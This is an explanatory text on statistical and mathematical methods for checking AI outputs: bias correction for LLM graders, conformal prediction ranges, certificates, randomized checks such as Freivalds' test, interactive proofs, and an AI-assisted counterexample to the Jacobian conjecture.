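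Many researchers instead check that the grader agrees well with people on a small sample, then analyse its grades as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that this produces false positives, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect".

A more consistent grader can produce more false positives, probably because a small, constant bias looks significant when scores have little random variation. Suppose two chatbots are equally good and each answers the same 400 questions, but the grader adds 0.1 points to each of one chatbot's scores because of its style. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, a test with a stated type I error rate of 5% wrongly finds a difference 17% of the time. If a more consistent grader reduces the standard deviation to 0.5,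 this happens 98% of the time.

In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a real AI grader that had reached "substantial agreement" with people produced a highly significant finding that was entirely false. The researchers in the scenario had been careful, combining several AI graders and having two people score a random subset. They could have used these human grades to make a correction, but they used them only to justify trusting the grader.

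Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies the correction automatically. It can compare three models on 80 questions each with 25 human labels, but it gives no results with fewer than 15. His rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using if its squared correlation with human grades is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2.

Comparing two groups requires a separate correction for each. In Mozer's example, an AI scores pupils' essays in an experiment on teaching methods. Suppose the new method leads pupils to write in a tidy, structured style, and the AI scores their essays 0.5 points too high but the other group's only 0.1 points too high. A single correction for all the essays shifts both averages by the same amount, so the new method still appears 0.4 points better than it is, however many essays are checked. Measuring the AI's error separately in each group removes this bias.

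*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a yes/no grader in a different way. It uses the human labels to estimate the grader's sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Applied to the damp complaints, these are 105/115, or 91%, and 345/385, or 90%. The standard correction is:

*true share = (AI's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

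This gives (0.30 + 0.896 − 1)/(0.913 + 0.896 − 1), or about 24%, almost the same answer as PPI. But PPI is safer if the AI may be useless, because an AI that flips a coin has a sensitivity and specificity of 50%, which makes this formula divide by zero.

### A sample that is not random

The correction can mislead if the complaints people check don't represent the rest. Suppose the regulator's staff check 500 complaints that arrived by email, because those are the easiest to open. People who write emails may describe their problem more clearly, so the AI makes fewer mistakes with them, say 12 complaints wrongly marked and 7 missed. The corrected estimate is then 29%, with a margin of 1.7 points. It is 5 points too high and looks more precise than the right answer.

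Song and colleagues tested a severe version of this with US housing data. They made expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to enter the checked sample as cheap ones, then estimated how prices depend on income and other factors. Every method gave biased results, including the one that did not use the AI. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

Researchers can correct for items' unequal chances of being sampled if they know those chances. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a version of PPI in which each person's answer has a survey weight. If one complaint was four times as likely to enter the sample as another, it gets a quarter of the other's weight. When nobody knows the chances, researchers can compare the checked and unchecked items on whatever facts they have for both, such as length or date. A large difference suggests that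 the sample isn't random, but a small one doesn't prove that it is, because the two groups may differ in something nobody recorded.

### A model that has seen the answers

An AI trained on the checked items makes unusually small errors on them, so the correction is too small and the interval too narrow. In Song and colleagues' housing test, 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time. The test also shows that the results depend heavily on the amount of overlap between the training data and the checked items. The table gives their results for PPI++ when the training data included the 1,000 records later used as the check.

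| Training records | Share that later served as the check | How often the 90% intervals contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 4% | 92–93% |
| 5,600 | 18% | 70–93% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 47–88% |

The ranges cover the four estimated quantities. A small overlap did no visible harm in this test, but that may not hold for a different model.

The regulator's staff would make the same mistake if they rewrote the AI's instructions until it agreed with their 500 labels, because this fits the AI to those labels just as training does. They should use a separate set of complaints to improve the instructions and then draw a fresh sample.

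*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method for when true labels are too scarce to set some aside. Researchers divide the labelled items into, say, ten parts and train ten models, each on a different nine of the parts. They measure each model's errors on the part it has not seen, and average the ten models' predictions for the rest of the collection. Each labelled item therefore helps train nine models and check the tenth.

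Zrnic and Candès used this method to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. They had satellite images and between 319 and 957 true labels from field visits. Their intervals were narrower than both those from the field visits alone and those from ordinary PPI with some of the labels set aside for training. The gain still depends on a good model. When Song and colleagues applied the same method to housing data, the intervals were about as wide as those from the true labels alone, and sometimes wider, until the researchers added a measurement that strongly predicted the price.

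Mozer points out that companies often update their language models without notice. If one version labels the sample and a later version labels the rest, the errors measured in the sample are those of the earlier version, even though the later one produced most of the labels. Labelling the whole collection with one version before drawing the sample prevents this mismatch.

### True labels that are false

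PPI treats the human labels as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* states this assumption and also assumes that the labelers either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.

Suppose 30% of the complaints are about damp, but the staff miss a fifth of these because tenants write about "black spots" or "a smell". The staff's labels then give a figure of 24%, and PPI will change the AI's correct figure of 30% to match. Larger samples only make the wrong answer look more certain. This failure may become more common as AI improves, because more of the disagreements between the AI and the staff will be the staff's mistakes.

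The regulator can have a second person read some of the complaints independently, and ask an expert to decide where the two readers disagree. Staff also need to label each complaint before they see the AI's label. If they tend to accept the AI's label, they will find too few of its errors.

### A population that has changed

The measured error applies to the collection the sample came from. Suppose the regulator took its sample in winter and, to save work, subtracts the same 6 points in summer, when only 10% of complaints are about damp. The AI still recognises 91% of the damp complaints and wrongly marks about 10% of the others, but there are now many more of the others. It marks 18.5% of all complaints, so its average error grows to 8.5 points, and the old correction gives 12.5% instead of 10%.

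The formula with sensitivity and specificity would give the right answer here, because only the share of damp complaints has changed. It would fail if the complaints themselves changed, for example if a new online form led tenants to describe damp in different words. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extend PPI to certain changes of population, but the user must know what kind of change has occurred. The user doesn't need to know this if they draw a new random sample from the summer complaints.

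## Turning AI predictions into ranges with known coverage

Conformal prediction shows how far a single AI prediction may be from the truth, which correcting the AI's average error doesn't show. It puts a range around each new prediction, and these ranges contain the truth at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. Statisticians call this rate the coverage. The user needs past cases with known outcomes, but does not need to know how accurate the AI is.

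### The procedure

Suppose a housing association uses an AI to predict the cost of each damp repair, and wants ranges that contain the final bill 90% of the time. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Choose an AI and change nothing about it afterwards.
2. Collect past repairs with known costs that nobody used to train the AI. The association has 99.
3. Let the AI predict each of these costs, and record the size of each error, whether the prediction was too high or too low.
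4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Here it is £140.
5. Put that margin around each new prediction. If the AI predicts £600, the range is £460 to £740.

With n past cases and a target of 1 − α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where:

*k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up*

If k is larger than n, the range has to be infinite. A finite range therefore needs at least 9 past cases for a 90% target, 19 for a 95% target, and 99 for a 99% target.

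### Why the coverage holds for any AI

If the new repair is one more case of the same kind as the 99 past repairs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The range contains the true cost if the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest past error, which means that it takes one of the first 90 places. The probability of this is 90/100, and ties can only raise it.

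The argument uses the order of the errors but not their size. A worse AI makes larger errors on past and new repairs alike, so the new error is still equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that this works for any model and any number of past cases. If the past repairs came from the AI's training data, however, the new error would tend to be among the largest.

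If the AI named a random figure between £0 and £5,000, the 90th smallest error might be £3,800, and a prediction of £600 would give a range of £0 to £4,400. Such ranges would still contain the true cost 90% of the time, but they would be too wide to help anyone plan a budget.

When the answer is a category, the range becomes a list of every label to which the AI gives a probability above a threshold set from past cases. *MRC-Net*, a study of plant diseases, shows that these lists get longer when the AI is less accurate. On one collection of images, the AI's first choice was right only 38.9% of the time. Its lists contained the right disease 90.8% of the time, but they named 2.68 diseases on average. On two easier collections, coverage was also about 90%, and the lists averaged close to one disease.

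### Correcting the ranges that language models give

Language models can give their own ranges, but these are usually too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for forecasts with 90% ranges. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the answer 79.1% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% ranges contained the answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time.

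Conformal prediction can correct such ranges. For each past question, Epstein and colleagues measured how far the true answer fell outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if the answer was inside. They took the appropriate quantile of these distances and widened every new range by that amount at each end. Coverage rose to about 99%. A score that penalises both wide ranges and misses fell by more than half, so the better coverage outweighed the added width.

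*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) instead stretches each range in proportion to its width. For example, if a model estimates 20% with a range of 18% to 22%, and past answers show that ranges need to be three times as wide, the new range is 14% to 26%. If a model gives wider ranges for harder questions, the corrected ranges are also wider for those questions. The researchers asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' own 95% ranges contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time. After the correction, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, settings and topic. Newer models may give better ranges, and the correction would then widen them less.

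### Calibrating only once

The 90% is an average over all the sets of past cases the association might have collected. In practice, the association collects one set and uses the same margin for years. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) makes this objection about clinics, whose patients depend on the coverage that one set happens to give.

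The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues contains a formula for how much this coverage varies if the cases are independent draws from the same population. For 19 out of 20 sets of past cases, the coverage lies between about 83% and 95% with 99 cases per set, and between about 88% and 92% with 999. A cautious user can use a larger past error as the margin. If the association uses the 95th smallest of its 99 errors instead of the 90th, the chance that its long-run coverage is below 90% falls from about 46% to 2.5%.

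### A test in radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, specialists plan how much radiation each part of the body should receive. An AI can predict this plan from scans, but a wrong dose could damage a healthy organ or spare a tumour. *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction* (Brodeur, Charest and Archambault, 2026) tested ranges around such predictions for people with head and neck cancer. The AI averaged the predictions of 16 neural networks, and its average error was 2.5 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose. The researchers set the widths of the ranges with 50 patients and tested them on another 50, repeating this for 25 random splits of the patients.

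Each patient has a dose at a huge number of points, and an AI that misjudges one patient gets many neighbouring points wrong together. The researchers therefore did not treat the points as separate cases, and reduced each patient to a single error. In one version, this was the largest error anywhere in the body, so the ranges had to be right at every point. In another, it was an error that 90% of the patient's points did not exceed. The researchers aimed to succeed for 90% of patients.

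| What the ranges must contain | Patients for whom they did | Width in tumour targets | Width in organs at risk | Width elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose at every point | 91% | 45.5 Gy | 56.1 Gy | 43.9 Gy |
| The dose at 90% of points | 90% | 17.9 Gy | 17.9 Gy | 17.7 Gy |
| The dose at 90% of points in each region, with separate margins | 90–91% | 8.6 Gy | 15.4 Gy | 19.2 Gy |

All three versions achieved the promised coverage, but the first is of little practical use when the possible doses run from 0 to 80 Gy. The researchers also tried making ranges wider wherever the 16 networks disagreed. This generally helped when the ranges had to cover 90% of points. When they had to cover every point, the typical range in the organs at risk grew to the full 80 Gy, because a single point where the networks agree on a wrong dose is enough to inflate the margin everywhere.

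Brodeur and colleagues warn that even the narrower ranges may be too wide for clinical use. One reason is that a patient can have several acceptable plans. Doctors may sacrifice either salivary gland to spare the other, so the range for each gland runs from low to high doses. Together, the ranges also include plans that give both glands a high dose, which no doctor would accept.

### When new cases differ from past ones

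The rank argument requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. If staff draw cases at random from a finished collection and look up the true outcomes, the random draw makes those cases exchangeable with the rest. A random draw can't include repairs that haven't happened yet, so exchangeability with future cases has to be assumed. The guarantee still doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy, but the user has to trust that new cases will resemble past ones.

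Suppose the errors in the repair example follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £85, which gives the margin of £140. If materials become more expensive and every repair costs £85 more, coverage falls from 90% to 74%. If the increase is £170, coverage falls to 36%. The width of the ranges doesn't change, so nobody will notice the drop in coverage until the bills arrive.

Such failures can be severe. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease. Four met a 90% coverage target on patients from the original dataset, but coverage for all five was between 21% and 25% on patients from another dataset. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports that 90% ranges for steel strength fell 52.4 percentage points short of their target coverage on steel from a data source that the researchers had held out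 entirely.

If the user knows how the mix of cases has changed, reweighting can restore the coverage. Suppose houses made up 20% of past repairs and flats 80%, but new repairs are split equally. When choosing the margin, the association counts each past house 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each flat 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. This works only if the costs of repairing each type of home haven't changed. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that the proof also assumes the user knows the correct weights, but in practice the user usually has to estimate them.

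If the population changes gradually, the user can give recent cases more weight. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), coverage then stays approximately right, with a loss that depends on the speed of the change. Updating the margin whenever a new outcome arrives may be enough, without special weights. *pyconformal* (2026) did this for forecasts of three real time series, and its 90% ranges contained the outcome 90.8% to 91.3% of the time.

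These remedies need true outcomes or information about how the population has changed. When a new population has no true labels yet, *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) sets the threshold using labels that the AI itself gives the new cases. This reduced the loss of coverage but made the lists longer. The guarantee depends on how accurate the AI is and how much the population has changed, so this is a limited trust use.

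### Coverage overall and for individuals

Even when past and new cases are exchangeable, ranges with 90% coverage overall can be wrong for every patient in a group that makes up a tenth of the total. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25.

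*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals to predict whether patients would die in hospital. In one test, the lists of possible outcomes included the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, just below the 90% target. But among patients who died, only 16.1% had a list that included death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the lists could miss most deaths and still come close to the target.

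A poor AI can therefore affect who gets wrong ranges, even though it cannot change the overall rate of wrong ranges. When You and colleagues divided the AI's predicted odds of death by four, the ranking of patients by risk stayed the same and overall coverage barely changed, but coverage among patients who died fell to 2.4%.

The remedy is to choose the important groups in advance and set a separate margin for each, using only past cases from that group. The rank argument then applies within each group. In the hospital test, setting separate thresholds by predicted risk and outcome raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8%. But the AI could not separate the two outcomes well enough to keep the lists short, so for 63.7% of patients the list included both survival and death, which gives the doctor no information.

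No method can extend this guarantee to every individual without further assumptions. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for each exact combination of a patient's characteristics, in any population. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if some of these characteristics vary continuously, the method's range for a numerical outcome must be infinitely wide at least 90% of the time, even in populations where outcomes are easy to predict.

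For the proof, suppose one person in a million has exactly Maria's age, weight and test results, and the drug lowers every such person's blood pressure by 80 points. A set of 99 past patients would include one of these people less than 0.01% of the time, so the data would almost always look the same as data from an ordinary population without them. To provide the promised coverage in the population with them, the method must include 80 in Maria's range at least 90% of the time. Because the data so rarely differ, it must also include 80 almost as often in the ordinary population. The same argument works for any other number and for even rarer groups, so Maria's range has to include practically every number.

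A weaker promise would be 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including groups nobody thought of in advance. The user can achieve this with ranges that have 99% coverage overall. Those ranges miss only 1% of cases, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, 90% of that group is still covered. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this. With 99 past repairs, the margin for 99% coverage is the largest of the 99 errors, so a single badly mispredicted repair would set the width of every range.

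## Asking for answers that can be checked

Statistical guarantees cover many answers at once. To rely on a particular answer, the user has to check it, and whether they can often depends on what they asked for. If a teacher asks an AI whether 30 pupils can form two teams with no rivals on the same team, the AI may just answer "yes", which she has no way to check. If she asks for the teams themselves, she can check them against her list of rivals.

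### From program checkers to certificates

The theory behind such requests goes back to Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). They asked how a user can confirm a program's answer to one input without proving that the program is right on every input. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, describe two conditions that Blum and Kannan's checker has to meet:

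- If the program's answer to this input is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.
- If the program is right on every possible input, the checker accepts the answer with high probability.

The first condition is soundness, which protects the user. The second is completeness, which only saves effort. Completeness is weak here because it doesn't cover a program that is right on this input but wrong on others, and practically every AI is wrong on some inputs. A checker could therefore meet both conditions and still reject all of an AI's right answers.

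Certifying algorithms avoid this problem by producing a certificate with each answer, so the checker has to judge only that answer. Mehlhorn and Näher adopted the idea after finding a bug in LEDA, their software library. One of its programs tested whether a network could be drawn without crossing lines. For some networks it wrongly answered "no", and it gave users nothing they could use to check that answer.

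The teacher can ask for a certificate even if the answer is "no". Say Ann and Bob are rivals, and so are Bob and Cy, Cy and Dee, Dee and Eve, and Eve and Ann. If Ann is on the red team, Bob must be on the blue team, Cy on red, Dee on blue and Eve on red. But Eve and Ann are rivals, so no split works. Any ring of an odd number of rivals leads to the same contradiction.

The teacher has to understand why an odd ring rules out a split, because the soundness of the check depends on that fact. She doesn't need to know that an odd ring exists whenever a split is impossible. That theorem gives completeness, which means a good enough AI can always supply either the teams or an odd ring.

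Many other questions have certificates like this:

| Question | Answer with a certificate | Why the certificate is enough |
|---|---|---|
| What is the largest whole number that divides both 1,001 and 357? | 7, because 5 × 1,001 − 14 × 357 = 7 | 7 divides both, and any number that divides both must also divide 7 |
| Do x + y = 10, y + z = 7 and x + 2y + z = 20 have a common solution? | No, add the first two equations | The sum is x + 2y + z = 17, which contradicts the third equation |
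| Is Okafor on an alphabetical list of a million names? | No, entries 612,408 and 612,409 are Okada and Okello | Okafor would have to stand between them |

The last certificate works only if the list is in alphabetical order. Checking that would mean going through the whole list, so the user has to trust whoever sorted it.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had posed in 1939. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he announced the result in a short post on X that contained the formulas. Others had verified it by the next morning in London, according to Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026).

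The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of space to a new point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. In three dimensions, a map consists of three formulas, one for each new coordinate. Each formula has a rate of change in the x, y and z directions, which makes nine rates in all. The Jacobian determinant is a number calculated from these nine, and it measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near a given point. If it is not zero at a point, the map keeps all the points very close to that one separate. Keller's conjecture was:

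*If the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that is also polynomial.*

An inverse has to send each new point back to a single old point. So to disprove the conjecture, it is enough to find a map with a constant, non-zero determinant that sends two different points to the same place. A map can do this and still keep neighbouring points apart. For example, neighbouring points on a spiral car park ramp are in different places when seen from above, but a car on the second floor can be exactly above a car on the first.

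Alpöge's map sends the point (x, y, z) to (F₁, F₂, F₃), where:

*F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)*

*F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)*

*F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z*

It sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

| Point | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

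The arithmetic is easy because xy is −3/2 at both of the last two points, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2.

The determinant takes more work. At the point (0, 0, 0), six of the nine rates are zero and the others are 1, 1 and 2, which gives a determinant of −2. Showing that it is −2 everywhere requires multiplying it out with x, y and z left as letters. Each formula contains z only to the first power, so the determinant has no power of z above z². The terms with z² are 18, −27 and 9 times x⁴(1 + xy)⁴, which add up to zero. The terms with z also cancel, as does everything else except −2. Algebra software can do this in an instant.

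Finding the map is much harder than checking it. Terence Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that formulas of degree seven could give a determinant of degree 18, in which about 1,300 coefficients would all have to be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao therefore considered it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

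*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the result with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. The paper defines the rates of change inside Isabelle, writes out all nine, and proves that the determinant is −2 for every x, y and z, rather than importing the determinant from algebra software. It also proves that the three points are different, that the map sends them to the same point, and that the map has no polynomial inverse. An AI helped write the proof, but this doesn't weaken it, because Isabelle checked the final version.

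The same proof covers every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. It does not settle the conjecture in two dimensions.

The AI's opinion of the result doesn't matter. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Anyone who doubts the announcement or the reply can check the counterexample by working through the table above and multiplying out the determinant.

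But a certificate doesn't have to explain why a result is true. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained that the result gave the "how" without the "why". Tao and others soon supplied much of the explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a cubic with three different roots splits into such a pair in three ways, because any of the roots can belong to the linear factor. The map is a version of this multiplication, restricted to a carefully chosen set of pairs, which is why it sends three points to the same place. Tao could verify by calculation that this set has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space, but he had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

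Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, derived essentially the same map by hand, though he already knew the answer. He also describes a shorter certificate that the map has no polynomial inverse. F₃ factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If the map had a polynomial inverse, substituting it into F₃ would give a single variable, which cannot be the product of two nonconstant polynomials.

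### Checks with a known chance of error

Some checks are quick because they test only one consequence of the right answer. An old test for multiplication, which al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra, uses the sums of the digits. To check an AI's answer to 83 × 97, we first add the digits of 83 to get 11, then the digits of 11 to get 2. The digits of 97 add up to 16, and the digits of 16 add up to 7. Since 2 × 7 = 14, and 1 + 4 = 5, the digits of the product must also reduce to 5. The digits of the right answer, 8,051, do, but so do the digits of 8,501, so an answer with the two middle digits swapped would also pass.

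The test compares remainders after division by 9, so it misses every error that is a multiple of 9. A better test divides by a prime that the user picks at random after seeing the answer. Any error is a multiple of only a few primes. For example, 8,501 is 450 too high, and the test would miss this only if the user picked 2, 3 or 5.

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds used randomness to check the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. By the ordinary method, multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications. Suppose an AI claims that C is the product of A and B. The user can check this as follows:

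1. Make a list r by tossing a coin for each column of C, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

One round takes about 3 million multiplications, so 20 rounds take about 60 million, or 6% of the original work.

For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI gives (19, 22) and (43, 51). There are four equally likely lists:

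| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

A wrong matrix of any size passes a round with probability at most one half. Once the user has tossed every coin except the one for a wrong entry's column, changing that last coin from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in the entry's row by exactly the size of the error. The gap can therefore be zero for at most one of the two outcomes.

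The chance that a wrong matrix passes 20 rounds, each with new coin tosses, is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A correct matrix always passes. If the user keeps asking after each rejection and the AI offers a thousand wrong matrices, the chance that any of them passes is at most about 0.1%.

The user can also replace the coins with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. At most one of these values can hide the error, so a single round has at most a one in a million chance of missing it. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* uses random numbers between 0 and 1 in the same way. Computers round these numbers, so the user has to tolerate small differences and may miss small errors.

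The AI must not know the random numbers before it delivers the matrix. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column.

A similar test works for the determinant in the Jacobian example. Someone without algebra software could pick x, y and z at random from a set of 18 million whole numbers and calculate the determinant at that point. Because the determinant has degree at most 18, if it were not −2 everywhere, the chance of getting −2 would be at most 18 in 18 million, or one in a million.

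### Proving that an answer is close to the best

An AI proposes a 1,050-kilometre delivery route to a company. The company can easily check that the route visits every customer and that the distances add up, but not that the route is the shortest. Comparing it with every other route is impractical, because even 20 stops allow about 60 million billion round trips.

The company can also ask for a lower bound, meaning a length that no route can beat. If the AI proves that every route is at least 1,000 kilometres long, the proposed route of 1,050 kilometres is at most 50 kilometres, or 5%, longer than the best one.

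One way to prove a lower bound on the length of a route is to give each stop a number of kilometres, chosen so that the numbers for any two stops add up to no more than the distance between them. If two stops are 30 kilometres apart, their numbers can be 10 and 20 but not 15 and 20. Every leg of a route is then at least as long as the sum of the numbers at its two ends. A round trip has two legs at each stop, so its length is at least twice the sum of all the numbers. If the numbers add up to 500, no route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. To check the proof for 100 stops, a computer has to check only 4,950 pairs.

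This check is sound however the AI chose the numbers. The computer rejects them if they are too large for some pair of stops. If they are too small, the bound is valid but weak, and it makes a good route look worse than it is. Even the best bound of a given type can be lower than the length of the shortest route. McConnell and colleagues give an example in which the shortest route has length 10, but a more powerful method proves only that no route is shorter than 9. A company that had found the shortest route could conclude from that bound only that its route was at most about 11% longer than the best one.

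Rounding can also invalidate a bound, because programs for such problems usually calculate with rounded numbers and can report a wrong optimum. As a remedy, McConnell and colleagues describe finding the solution with fast, rounded arithmetic and then verifying it with exact fractions. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) also used exact fractions to verify a series of further counterexamples. Claude had assisted with the proofs.

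### Answers without short certificates

"No solution exists" and "this is the best design" are claims about every possible candidate, so an AI can't prove them by showing a single candidate. The ring of rivals and the contradictory equations are special cases that have short certificates.

A seating plan with many different rules is usually harder. There are about a billion billion ways to seat 60 guests at two tables. To prove that none of them obeys all the rules, the AI can rule out many plans at once, such as every plan that puts the bride's parents at different tables. But McConnell and colleagues note that for general logical puzzles, such a proof may be exponentially long. Each line of the proof is easy to check, so the user still doesn't need to trust the AI, but there may be too many lines to write down or read.

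Sometimes a long proof is practical. McConnell and colleagues describe a route through 85,900 cities that researchers proved to be the shortest. After a program found the route, the researchers divided all possible routes into groups, such as those that use a particular road and those that don't, and proved that no group contained a shorter one. Oertel has developed a general system for certifying the answers of such optimisation programs, with a formally verified checker.

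A claim that a design is the best is even harder to check if nobody can list the possible designs or say exactly what makes one better than another. The user can often replace "best" with a threshold. For example, an engineer could ask for a bracket that weighs less than 200 grams and holds 50 kilograms, then build the AI's design, weigh it and test whether it holds the load. But if the AI fails to find one, she has learned nothing about whether such a bracket exists.

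### Questioning an untrusted prover

An AI can prove some claims of this kind by answering questions instead of handing over a certificate. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) laid the foundations for such interactive proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. In the paper's 1985 version, they stress that the recipient of the proof must actively ask questions.

Suppose an engineer has two wiring diagrams, each with 50 numbered components. If they show the same circuit with the numbers shuffled, an AI can prove it by listing which number in one diagram corresponds to which in the other. If the AI says that the circuits are different, there is no such list, but the engineer can test the claim:

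1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams.
2. She shuffles its numbers at random and shows the AI the result.
3. She asks which diagram it came from.

If the circuits are different, a capable AI can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled diagram contains no information about the coin, so as long as she keeps the toss secret, even an AI with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. The chance of it fooling her with 20 right answers in a row, with a new toss and shuffle each time, is less than one in a million.

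In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time (*State of the Art Report*, 2023). One such problem is showing that no seating plan obeys all the rules. But a real AI, unlike the prover in the theory, has limited computing power. If it can't answer the questions, the user has to reject a claim that may be true.

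With two provers, the questioner can verify even longer computations by questioning them separately and comparing their answers, as detectives do with two suspects. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a proof that the questioner's work then grows very slowly with the length of the computation. The provers may agree on a story beforehand but must not communicate during the questioning. Someone could use two AIs in this way without trusting either, but would have to keep them apart.

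Developers can also train a model to convince a checker. Zhang and colleagues describe Self-Proving Models, which Amit and colleagues introduced in 2025. Such a model answers a question and then proves its answer to a fixed checker that people have specified. The checker has to be sound against every possible prover, but the researchers measure the model's success rate only as an average over a certain range of questions. If a model succeeds on 90% of ordinary questions, the user can rely on those answers and has to find another way to answer the rest. On unusual questions, the success rate might fall to zero, but the checker would still reject wrong answers.

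### Laboratory tests

A physical experiment can sometimes settle a question that no calculation can. For example, an AI might propose molecules to block an enzyme involved in a disease. Chemists can make the molecules, add them to the enzyme and measure its activity. The measurement doesn't depend on why the AI chose a molecule, so the chemists don't have to trust its predictions. They need to trust only the laboratory test, called an assay, and their check that each tube contains the molecule the AI proposed.

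Assays give some wrong results. If only 20 of 1,000 proposed molecules work, an assay that passes 90% of these and 2% of the others will pass about 18 good molecules and 20 bad ones. Testing these 38 again would leave about 16 good ones and probably no bad ones, if the errors in the two tests are independent.

Molecules that look effective in an assay often are not. Many assays measure activity through a glow or a change of colour, and a molecule that absorbs the light will look effective every time it is tested. If developers train the AI on these results, it may learn to propose more molecules of this kind. To catch these false positives, chemists can use a second assay that works on a different principle, such as one that directly measures whether the molecule attaches to the enzyme.

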